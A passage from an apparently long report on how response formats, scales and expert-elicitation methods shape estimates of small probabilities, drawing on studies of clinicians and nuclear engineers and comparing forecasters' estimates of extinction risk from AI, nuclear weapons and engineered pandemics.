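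The average answers didn't differ systematically between the three formats. Unlike the institute's survey, this comparison shows that a new response format need not shift the level of the answers. But the events were mostly familiar and had fairly large chances. The Dutch magnifier also enlarged whatever part of the line people had clicked on, so unlike Woloshin's, it gave them no cue that the answer should be small.

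The researchers checked the answers against people's health and behaviour. For example, older people gave higher estimates of their chance of dying, and estimates of catching flu without a vaccination were related to who got vaccinated over the next four months. These correlations were similar in all three formats, and where they differed, they were slightly higher for the lines than for the box. They are good evidence about how the answers compare with one another, but not about whether the answers are too high or too low overall, since dividing every answer by 100 would leave the correlations unchanged. Participants liked the plain line best, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend it over the box and the magnifier.

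Lines can also cause problems when experts have to give many estimates. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), doctors marked several probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus on a single line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They complained that the line gave them very little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. Frequencies were hard to use too, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and the doctors found it difficult or even impossible to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of features. A "1 in X" chance of human extinction is even harder to picture, because nobody has seen a single case.

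### When 50% means "no idea"

Many people answer 50% to say that they are unsure, not to estimate a probability. People who were asked to think aloud while answering often used the phrase "fifty-fifty" in this way. In earlier work, Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that people were more likely to say that they had no idea, or that nobody could know, when explaining a 50% than when explaining other answers. The answers of people who gave such explanations were also less strongly related to their actual health.

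When an event is unlikely, respondents who write 50% because they have no idea can badly distort the mean. Suppose 90% of respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and the other 10% write 50% because they don't know. The mean is 9.5%, nearly twice the estimate of everyone with an opinion, while the median stays at 5%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean for extinction or disempowerment was more than three times the median. Some of that gap may come from people who wrote 50% because they had no better answer, though others do think catastrophe is as likely as not.

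Replacing the box with a line doesn't necessarily solve this. Earlier research suggests that people who would write 50% in a box to express ignorance may click anywhere on a line. If their clicks are spread evenly, they still average 50%, so the mean in the example remains 9.5%. But the spike at 50% disappears, so the analyst loses the best clue that some respondents were guessing.

The "1 in X" format may also just replace one way of saying "don't know" with another. People without an opinion have no reason to think of fifty-fifty when asked for X, but they can pick the last event on the list, as several people did in the institute's repeat survey. Uninformed respondents would then look very worried if they answered in percentages and unconcerned if they chose from a list of rare events.

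It is better to ask people directly what their number means. Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked half of their participants to explain six of their answers by choosing one of four statements. Two of the statements were that the number was a relatively good estimate, the third was that the participant had no idea, and the fourth was that nobody can know the chances. A survey on AI catastrophe could easily add this question and report the results with and without the people who had no idea. It should probably treat "nobody can know" separately, because an expert may choose that statement after years of thinking about the subject.

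### The plan to test comparisons

In September 2023 the institute announced that it wanted to find better ways of asking about very small chances. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that such chances are hard to study because people usually treat a tiny chance as zero, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it.

One proposed remedy, taken from psychophysics, is to show forecasters a reference value, such as the risk of being struck by lightning, and ask whether the risk in question is higher or lower. Three comparisons would be enough to place any estimate among seven reference events with chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in 10 million. For example, a forecaster who judges extinction by AI to be less likely than 1 in 10,000, then more likely than 1 in a million, then less likely than 1 in 100,000 has put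 its probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

This avoids asking for a number, but the starting point might still influence the answer. The institute could check by having half of the forecasters start at 1 in 10 and work down the list, and the other half start at 1 in 10 million and work up. If both halves reached the same answer, that would suggest the starting point affects comparisons less than it affected the public's percentages.

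The plan included two tests of the forecasters. In one, highly skilled forecasters with good incentives would judge events with tiny probabilities, to see whether they contradicted themselves. In the other, they would judge events in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probabilities. If a simulated event has a chance of exactly 1 in 100,000, an answer of 1 in 1,000 is 100 times too high. Researchers could then compare formats on accuracy as well as coherence.

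Morris says the results matter in practice because some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the plan, replied that the mistaken forecasts are probably mostly too high, because people rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001% and use 0.001% for anything extremely unlikely. In that case, a forecast of 0.000001% would need less upward correction than those advocates assume. Pinsent also suggested asking first for the order of magnitude and then for a more exact figure.

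By September 2024 Pavel Atanasov, a co-author of Karger's earlier paper on judging existential risk, was leading an experiment on low and moderate probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some formats were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but that only a few hundred people had taken part and the finding might not last. The institute doesn't seem to have published the results.

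Even if one format clearly did best, the test events would still differ from AI catastrophe. Karger suggested narrowing this gap in stages. Researchers could begin with this year's deaths from lightning, which they can look up, and then ask about the chance that a random person will die from lightning in fifty years, when technology may have changed the risk. A format that still did best as the statistics became less relevant would be a more credible choice for questions about extinction, for which there are no statistics.

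## Studies of clinicians, engineers and risk analysts

Response scales seem to influence even experienced professionals' probability estimates. When forensic clinicians, who assess mentally ill people for the courts, judged how likely patients were to become violent, changing the scale cut their average answer by more than half but didn't change how they ranked the patients. The Forecasting Research Institute tested its change of format only on the public, so studies of other professions are the best guide to how much a similar change might move AI experts' estimates.

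### Eight patients on two scales

In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) gave 137 forensic clinicians written descriptions of eight imaginary patients. The clinicians, mostly psychologists, had practised for an average of 12 years. The descriptions combined features such as past assaults, frequent anger and delusions. For each patient, the clinicians gave the probability that the patient would harm somebody within three years. They then said whether the patient was dangerous and whether to force treatment if the patient refused it.

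Seventy clinicians used an even scale, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The other 67 used a fine scale that ran from "less than 1 chance in 1,000" to "greater than 40%", with six options at or below 10%. The table gives the average answers.

| Patient | Even scale | Fine scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 38% |
| 2 | 62% | 35% |
| 3 | 52% | 27% |
| 4 | 52% | 27% |
| 8 | 39% | 15% |
| 7 | 26% | 5% |
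| 6 | 22% | 4% |
| 1 | 15% | 3% |
| All eight | 41% | 19% |

The patients are in the same order in both columns, and the columns have a correlation of 0.99, but the ratios are very different. On the even scale, patient 5 was rated about 4 times as likely as patient 1 to harm somebody, and on the fine scale about 13 times as likely. The correlation doesn't show this difference because it only measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and the ratios change if that line doesn't pass through zero. The psychophysical theories suggested that a new format would change ratios less than levels, but here the average level halved and the ratio between the extremes tripled.

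Part of the change in ratios comes from the answer options on each scale. A clinician who thought patient 1 had a 3% chance of harming somebody had to choose between 0% and 10% on the even scale. The averages on the fine scale also depend on a guess, because Slovic and Monahan counted every answer above 40% as 70%.

The clinicians' other answers suggest that the scale changed the probabilities they gave but not their opinions of the patients. They called about a third of the cases dangerous on either scale, and wanted to force treatment in 35%. But clinicians who gave a patient a 20% chance of harming somebody also called that patient dangerous 2% of the time on the even scale and 53% on the fine one.

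An earlier experiment with 191 people, mostly students, offers a probable explanation. Many of them had a personal threshold above which they called a patient dangerous. The median threshold was 60% on the even scale and 20% on the fine scale, but both were about 60% of the way along the list of options. People seem to have read the list as running from "safe" to "dangerous" and chosen a position on it, paying little attention to the numbers. Slovic and Monahan conclude that such probabilities show only which patient the clinician considers more likely to be violent.

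AI Impacts gives researchers a blank box, so they can't choose an answer by its position in a list of options. That could make their answers more stable than the clinicians', but they could also imagine a scale of their own.

### Real patients, frequencies and instruction

Imaginary patients may be harder to judge than real ones, although Slovic and Monahan suspected that real patients are harder because their histories are messier. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) tested this in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, using summaries of real cases. They wrote to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to harm somebody within six months of leaving hospital, and again gave lower probabilities when the scale had more options for small probabilities.

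The effect remained when the clinicians were asked how many patients out of a hundred like this one would harm somebody, and when they were taught how to make such judgments. The response rate was only 28%, but it rose to 42.6% and 46.6% in two later surveys of the academy's members. Slovic and Monahan (2013) have made the data from those two surveys available to other researchers in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998*.

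Clinicians gave lower estimates when they answered in frequencies, but considered a patient *more* of a risk at any given estimate. Frequencies also made patients seem more of a risk when clinicians read somebody else's figure. In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues recall that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues think that frequencies bring more frightening images to mind, since twenty violent people are easier to picture than a 20% chance that one person will be violent.

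A panel on AI risk could have the same problem. Experts might give a lower estimate when asked to answer in the form "1 in 200" than when asked for a percentage, but a minister might find "1 in 200" more alarming than 0.5%.

Slovic and Monahan did not want clinicians to return to simply calling patients "dangerous", even though such labels were more stable than the probabilities. Patient 4's chance of violence averaged 27% on one scale and 52% on the other, a difference that should matter to a court. They recommended relying on statistics about what similar patients went on to do.

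### Nuclear instructors and 295 pairs

In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted probabilities for the mistakes that power-plant operators make. Records were poor, partly because people who fear punishment don't report their errors. *Procedures for using expert judgment to estimate human-error probabilities*, a 1983 report by Seaver and Stillwell, describes five ways to get these probabilities from experts. One, "indirect numerical estimation", uses ratio judgments.

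Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, tested two of the five methods, paired comparisons and direct estimates. They did not test ratio judgments, so their evidence on relative methods covers only comparisons. Nineteen certified instructors who had watched many operators deal with simulated accidents considered 15 tasks involving whole systems and 20 simpler ones, such as using a particular instrument. For each of the 295 possible pairs within the two sets, they first said which mistake was more likely. They then gave a probability for each mistake on a scale that went down to 1 in 10 million.

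The instructors seldom contradicted themselves in the comparisons. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that nobody ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, they averaged 0.89 for the system tasks and 0.86 for the others. They also agreed with one another more in the comparisons (0.54 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement) than in the direct estimates (0.39 and 0.42). The comparisons had some advantage, though, because each task's rank came from 14 or 19 of them and its direct estimate from a single answer.

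On a logarithmic scale, the two methods' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 for the system tasks and 0.89 for the others. This shows that the instructors expressed much the same beliefs in both formats, but any mistaken belief would appear in both.

The real error rates were unknown, so Comer and colleagues compared the estimates with the best substitute, a standard handbook of human error whose figures are also estimates. The direct estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the handbook's figures, and the estimates from the comparisons had a correlation of 0.57. Simulator experiments had produced error rates for only four of the tasks. The instructors also gave lower and upper bounds for each probability, and the upper bound was usually at least 50 times the lower. Even so, one of the four simulator rates and three of the handbook's 20 figures were above the upper bound, and none was below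 the lower bound. The instructors may therefore have underestimated how often operators make errors, though four figures are weak evidence.

### The same choices with different anchors

Thurstone's method uses choices between pairs to place the tasks on a scale with no zero and no natural unit. To turn this scale into probabilities, Comer and colleagues needed "anchors", tasks whose error rates they could take from elsewhere. They tried three sources, using four anchors from each. The table gives the results for the mistakes that the instructors ranked as least and most likely among the 20 simpler tasks.

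| Source of the anchors | Least likely mistake | Most likely mistake | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors' direct estimates | 0.0006% | 6% | 10,000 |
| Handbook | 0.006% | 4% | 670 |
| Simulator experiments | 0.08% | 0.5% | 6 |

The instructors' choices are the same in every row, so the anchors alone determine whether the most likely mistake is 6 or 10,000 times as likely as the least likely one. The simulator's four error rates happened to be close together, so the estimates for all the other tasks also fell within a narrow range.

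Using fewer anchors made the results depend more on where the anchors came from. For one task, two anchors from the handbook gave an error probability 33 times as high as two from the instructors' direct estimates. With four anchors from each source, the difference was threefold.

If AI experts say only which of two catastrophes is more likely, and an analyst converts their choices into probabilities, the known probabilities used as anchors will set both the level of the estimates and the ratios between them. The experts will have supplied little more than the order. Ratio judgments depend less on anchors, because one known probability is enough to set the level.

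Comer and colleagues found little difference in quality between the methods and preferred direct estimates for practical reasons. Six experts are enough for direct estimates, while comparisons need at least 10 to 12. In half an hour, an expert can give 35 direct estimates with bounds or compare about 100 pairs, which covers only about 15 tasks. The instructors, however, were slightly more confident in their comparisons.

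### Scoring a task and converting the score

Another method from the nuclear industry is the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), in which experts assess the conditions someone works in rather than the probability that the person will make a mistake. Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984) illustrate it in *SLIM-MAUD* with an operator who must notice that an emergency pump has failed and take over by hand.

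The experts first list the conditions that affect success. They give 100 points to the one whose improvement would help most and score the others relative to it. Dividing by the total turns the points into weights. The experts then rate how good each condition is in the task at hand, and the task's score is

S = w(1) × r(1) + w(2) × r(2) + … + w(n) × r(n),

where each w is a weight and each r a rating. The points below come from Embrey and colleagues. The ratings, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), are invented.

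| Condition | Points | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the control panel | 100 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Training | 50 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Time available | 30 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Written procedures | 20 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Score S | | | | 0.50 |

A score of 0.5 says that this task is safer than one with 0.3 and riskier than one with 0.8, but not how often operators will fail. A common conversion is

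log₁₀ p = aS + b,

where p is the probability of an error. Two tasks with known error rates are enough to find a and b. Suppose operators fail once in 100 attempts at a task that scores 0.3, and once in 10,000 at a task that scores 0.8. The logarithms of these rates are −2 and −4, so

−2 = 0.3a + b and −4 = 0.8a + b.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = −4, and then b = −0.8. For the pump, log₁₀ p is −4 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −2.8, so the probability is 0.16%, or about 1 in 630.

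The answer depends on the form of the equation as well as on the known tasks. *Quantification of Human Error Rates Using a SLIM Based Approach* uses the logarithm of the error rate, as here, although its score rises with the likelihood of failure. Embrey and colleagues originally used the logarithm of the probability of *success*. With the same two known tasks, their version gives the pump an error probability of about 1 in 165, nearly four times as high as the error-rate version gives. It also gives a task with a score of 0.9 a success probability slightly above 100%. Embrey and colleagues say that the main justification for using logarithms is empirical, not theoretical, but testing the equation takes a third known task, because a straight line always fits two points exactly.

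Experts could score AI developers in the same way, on conditions such as security, testing and the quality of human oversight. The scores might show which company's systems are most likely to cause a disaster, but even calculating the ratio between two companies' probabilities requires a value for a. If a is −4, a company that scores 0.1 higher than another is 2.5 times less likely to cause a disaster, and if a is −10, it is ten times less likely.

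### A wheel for small chances

Decision analysts can set the scale without records of similar cases by using the reference lottery described at the start, in which the expert judges whether an event is more or less likely than a spin landing on a coloured slice of a wheel. If each question halves the remaining range, seven answers narrow the probability to a range less than one percentage point wide.

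The wheel supplies a reference probability that nobody disputes. It also avoids the boxes that misled the clinicians, because the expert never sees a list of numbers. But it works badly for very small chances. On a wheel 20 centimetres across, a 1% slice is about 6 millimetres wide at the rim, and a 1 in 10,000 slice is less than a tenth of a millimetre wide. An interviewer could instead ask about landing on the 1% slice twice in a row, which has the same 1 in 10,000 chance, but the expert would then need a feeling for how rare that is, which is much the same problem.

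Slovic and Monahan suggest that clinicians could place a patient on a scale marked with other events of known probability, or with "marker" patients whose positions experts have agreed on. This would rely on the clinicians' ordering, which stayed stable, and take the numbers from the markers. Slovic and Monahan did not test the idea. For AI, a panel would first have to agree on the markers, and experts who disagree about AI catastrophe by a factor of a hundred may well disagree about similar dangers too.

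### Testing the experts themselves

In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, described a method for finding the best experts rather than the best question. The analyst tests experts on questions from their own field to which the analyst knows the answers.

Experts don't give single numbers. For each quantity, such as how many hours a pump will run before it fails, they give three values: one they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. It is approximately

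P(χ² ≥ 2N × I), where I = s(1) × ln(s(1)/p(1)) + … + s(4) × ln(s(4)/p(4)).

N is the number of test questions, each s is the share of true answers that fell in a range, each p is the share that should have fallen in that range, and χ² has three degrees of freedom.

Take two experts who each answer ten test questions.

| | Lowest range | Lower middle | Upper middle | Highest range | Calibration score |
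|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges were too narrow, and six of the ten answers fell outside them. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. Even if B's ranges were twice as informative as A's by this measure, A would get more than 200 times B's weight. In practice, analysts often ignore experts whose calibration is as poor as B's.

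Comparing estimates with outcomes tests accuracy, which coherence checks can't do. The prospect of a court comparing their past estimates with what the patients did would have given the clinicians a reason to think about what 20% means. Such comparisons also reward people for admitting how little they know.

Cooke's book also covers models that turn paired comparisons into numbers. In one of them, the share of experts who say that component A will fail before component B is

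λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B)),

where each λ is a failure rate. If 80% choose A, its failure rate must be four times B's. Unlike Thurstone's scale, this one gives ratios directly, so a single known failure rate is enough to convert them all. But it reads the size of the ratio from how much the experts disagree, so like Thurstone's method it fails when they all choose A. Analysts usually check such data for circular choices and for agreement between experts, as Comer and colleagues did. Neither check would reveal an error that all the experts share.

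An analyst could ask AI experts test questions like Cooke's, such as what next year's benchmark scores or number of reported accidents will be. Their answers would show who is overconfident about AI in general, but not who can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance.

### Structured estimates of AI risk

Recent projects on AI risk have mostly borrowed the structure of these methods but still use direct estimates. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack in 2025. Its models divide an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts supplied estimates through a Delphi process, in which people answer separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. Language models acting as experts supplied additional estimates.

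The experts gave quantities with a margin of uncertainty instead of ratios or rankings. Because rankings can't be multiplied, quantities suit the next stage, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each step and combines the values into a total.

The result can still be relative. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $50 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 6%, the total becomes $72 million, or 1.44 times as much. If the true cost of each success is ten times higher, both totals are ten times too low, but the factor of 1.44 is still right. Splitting the problem into steps also helps experts say where they disagree, since one may doubt that AI will attract more attackers and another may doubt that it will help them succeed.

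Companies and police forces have records of cyberattacks, so analysts can start with a figure for a world without AI and ask experts only how AI would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel on major AI harms, which also asked for probabilities directly, had no such figure for the worst outcomes.

### Nothing of the same kind to measure against

Courts can follow patients after they leave hospital, and nuclear engineers can watch operators in a simulator. There are no known cases of AI catastrophe, so an analyst would have to calibrate the scale with smaller AI accidents or disasters caused by other technologies. Even if experts agreed that these were similar enough, nearly all would be far more common than extinction, so the estimate for extinction would lie outside the range of known probabilities.

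In the SLIM equation, an error in a known task's failure rate can distort estimates much more outside the range of the known tasks than within it. Suppose the analyst was wrong about the safer of the two known tasks, and operators really fail at it once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000. The equation then becomes log₁₀ p = −2S − 1.4. For the pump, whose score of 0.5 lies between the two known tasks, the estimate rises from 1 in 630 to 1 in 250, a factor of 2.5. For a task with a perfect score of 1, which lies outside them, it rises from about 1 in 63,000 to 1 in 2,500, a factor of 25. The analyst also can't tell from the known tasks whether the straight line continues that far.

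## Existing comparisons of AI with other dangers

Published forecasts already allow a rough comparison of AI with other dangers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction by AI was eight times the superforecasters', but AI made up a similar share of the total risk of extinction in both groups. The groups differed much more, however, on AI's relative risk for earlier dates, for catastrophes short of extinction, and when AI was compared with engineered pandemics alone.

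### How the tournament worked

Eighty-nine superforecasters and 80 experts took part shortly before ChatGPT came out. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they read each other's arguments and could revise their numbers. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years.

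The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. In a summary of the AI forecasts, Hadshar reports that the people who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, and 3% among all 29. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, though this doesn't mean they had misjudged the risk from AI.

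The experts may not have been typical of their fields. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

### AI's share of the risk of extinction

The table divides each group's median for extinction by AI by its median for extinction from any cause, both by 2100.

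| Group | AI | Any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3% | 6% | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% | 38% |
| Public, percentages | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| Public, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million | 50% |

AI's share stays between 38% and 50% throughout, although the public's two sets of estimates differ by nearly six orders of magnitude. One would expect this pattern if people broadly agree on how AI compares with other dangers and differ mainly in how they attach numbers to danger. The tournament's individual answers give this explanation some support. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks.

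In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for the project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Many sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high, so some of them may have used a small number to express the same concern that others express with a large one. But the gap also reflects different expectations about the future. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

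### Problems with the shares

A ratio of medians can differ greatly from what most people in the group believe, as these three invented forecasters show.

| Forecaster | AI | Any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 6% | 8% |
| B | 3% | 3.3% | 91% |
| C | 10% | 11% | 91% |
| Median | 3% | 6% | 91% |

The medians for AI and for any cause are the same as the real experts', and dividing the AI median by the median for any cause gives 50%. But two of the three forecasters think AI accounts for 91% of the risk, and none thinks its share is near half.

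Geometric means avoid this problem. If the same people answer both questions, the ratio of the geometric means equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios:

GM(AI) / GM(any cause) = GM(AI / any cause).

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* calculates that, across all the tournament's participants and leaving out answers of zero, the geometric mean for AI was 40.3% of the geometric mean for extinction from any cause. Nearly the same people answered both questions, so the average individual share was probably close to 40% too. That is reassuring about the first table, but an average can hide a lot of disagreement. The three invented shares, for example, have a geometric mean of 41%.

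The experts' share also mixes two groups, because the 3% comes from AI experts and the 6% from experts in all the tournament's fields. Experts in other fields gave a median of 2% for AI, which would make AI's share a third.

Shares can't vary as much as levels, because they can't exceed 100%. Two people who both attribute at least a quarter of the risk to AI can't differ by more than a factor of four in their shares, even if one thinks extinction is a million times as likely as the other does. The ratio of the risk from AI to the risk from all other causes combined has no upper limit. It is 1 for the experts (3% against 3%) and 0.6 for the superforecasters (0.38% against 0.62%). These ratios are still close, so the limit doesn't fully explain why the two groups' shares are similar.

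The choice of date matters more. In the superforecasters' medians, AI accounts for 1% of the risk of extinction by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 38% by 2100. The definition of the event also matters. For catastrophe by 2100, the experts' medians were 12% for AI and 20% for any cause, so AI's share was 60%. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 9.05%, so AI's share was 24%. The two groups' shares differ by a factor of 2.5, slightly more than their total probabilities of catastrophe do.

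It is also unclear which total to use when calculating AI's share of the risk. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of their median for extinction from any cause. The superforecasters may have had further causes in mind or given incoherent answers, and medians needn't add up even when every individual's answers do. The median for AI is 38% of the median for any cause but 81% of the sum of the separate medians.

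### AI and nuclear weapons

The experts and superforecasters seem to agree about AI and nuclear weapons too. Mandel (2023) points out in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* that both groups considered AI just over five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. The next table extends the comparison to other dates and to catastrophe, using medians reported by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. "Specialists" are AI experts for AI and nuclear experts for nuclear weapons.

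| AI's probability divided by that of nuclear weapons | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, specialists | 1 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.1 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Catastrophe, specialists | 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.53 |

The specialists' and superforecasters' ratios are close only for extinction by 2100. Their other ratios differ by factors of about 3 to 18. The groups also disagree about which catastrophe is more likely by 2100, with the specialists' medians higher for AI and the superforecasters' higher for nuclear weapons.

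For extinction by 2100, the specialists' median probabilities were 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear weapons, so the two groups' ratios of AI risk to nuclear risk were nearly the same. For catastrophe by 2100, the specialists' medians were 5.6 times as high for AI but only twice as high for nuclear weapons, so the groups differed more in their ratios of AI risk to nuclear risk than in their direct probabilities of a nuclear catastrophe.

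Even the match on extinction depends on which experts one counts. The ratio of 5.5 compares answers from two different groups, 29 people for AI and 13 others for nuclear weapons. Experts from outside each field gave medians of 2% for AI and 0.19% for nuclear weapons, a ratio of about 11.

It makes sense that the ratio changes between catastrophe and extinction, because many forecasters thought a nuclear war might kill a tenth of humanity but would probably leave survivors in the Southern Hemisphere or on remote islands. The same person can therefore answer "Is AI more dangerous than nuclear war?" differently depending on the death toll used as the threshold.

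Nuclear war is also a poor reference event for setting the absolute probability of AI catastrophe. The tournament's forecasters couldn't agree on a base rate. Most started from zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki didn't kill a tenth of humanity, while others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. The Forecasting Research Institute lists earlier estimates for roughly the next century that range from 0.005% to 1.58%, though some cover outcomes broader than extinction. If an AI catastrophe is five times as likely, its probability is between 0.025% and 7.9%.

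Mandel concludes that experts and the public agree that AI is the greatest danger to humanity, partly because their median probabilities of extinction by AI were close (3% for AI experts and 2% for the public). But the public didn't put AI first in that survey, where its median for extinction by nuclear weapons was also 2%. For extinction by 2030, the public's median was 1% for nuclear weapons, 1,000 times the 0.001% for AI.

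### AI and engineered pandemics

The groups disagree most clearly about engineered pandemics. The organisers feared that discussing them would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about them only in separate surveys before and after the main tournament. The table compares answers from the later survey with the other medians for extinction by 2100. The last column gives Toby Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe by 2120, which include 10% for AI.

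| Ratio | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to nuclear weapons | 5.5 | 5.1 | 100 |
| AI to engineered pandemics | 3 | 38 | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons to engineered pandemics | 0.55 | 7.4 | 0.03 |

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction, but the specialists' median was higher for engineered pandemics (1%) than for nuclear weapons (0.55%). Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that every group considered biological risks the least likely of the three to cause extinction, which doesn't fit the specialists' medians.

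Only seven biology experts answered the later survey, so their median could easily be unrepresentative. The superforecasters' median was also unstable, falling to about a tenth of its initial value over the tournament. Using the initial value with their final estimate for AI would lower the ratio from 38 to roughly 4, near the specialists' 3.

Ord and the superforecasters give similar probabilities for nuclear weapons (0.1% and 0.074%), but their ratios of AI risk to nuclear risk differ by a factor of 20. Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear weapons and natural dangers, but not on the levels, is therefore wrong for AI and nuclear weapons. Part of the difference in ratios may come from Ord's broader definition of catastrophe, which includes futures in which people survive under permanent AI control. Counting these futures raises the risk from AI but not the risk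 from nuclear war.

### Dividing money and effort

Before and after the tournament, participants also divided three resources among dangers: an extra $10,000, the working time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world that had so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest allocation every time, except that in the final survey the superforecasters gave the largest part of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

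An almost eightfold difference in estimated probability hardly changed the first choice on these questions, as one would expect if spending depends mainly on how dangers compare. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters considered AI underfunded, which would explain why they favoured it for extra money but not when starting from zero. But the answers don't show whether either group thought the money worth spending at all, because even somebody who considered every danger negligible had to give the $10,000 to something.

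A survey after the tournament can also be used to estimate how much the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would multiply the risk. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, compared with an unconditional 0.225% for extinction by AI. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The risk was therefore about 4.4 times as high for the superforecasters and 3 times as high for the experts, although the experts' unconditional median was about nine times the superforecasters'. In absolute terms, the experts' median rose more, by 4 percentage points compared with about 0.8. The multipliers may be too high, because the question about a world with AGI wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI.

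### Comparisons without a probability

Forecasters on the website Metaculus estimated how likely each of several dangers was to be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. In July 2023, according to Mandel, they gave AI 41%, nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change or geoengineering 5%, and nanotechnology 3%. These add up to 109%, even without asteroids or natural pandemics. Individual forecasters may still have been consistent, because different people answered each question and a pathogen designed by AI might be counted under both AI and biotechnology. The estimates don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. AI's 41% share amounts to a 0.41% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI if the probability of a global catastrophe is 1%, and a 20.5% chance if that probability is 50%.

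The best-known comparison of AI with other dangers is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of AI researchers and other industry leaders.

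The statement lists the three dangers together without ranking them or giving a probability. Someone can sign it whether they put the probability of extinction by AI at 0.1% or 50%. They can also agree with it while believing that nuclear war is ten times as likely, if they think that AI gets too little attention or that its dangers are easier to reduce.

The 2022 poll of computational linguists has a similar gap. It compared AI with all-out nuclear war only in the size of the harm, so respondents who agreed could still have believed that nuclear war was a hundred times as likely as an AI catastrophe.

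### Polls that rank dangers

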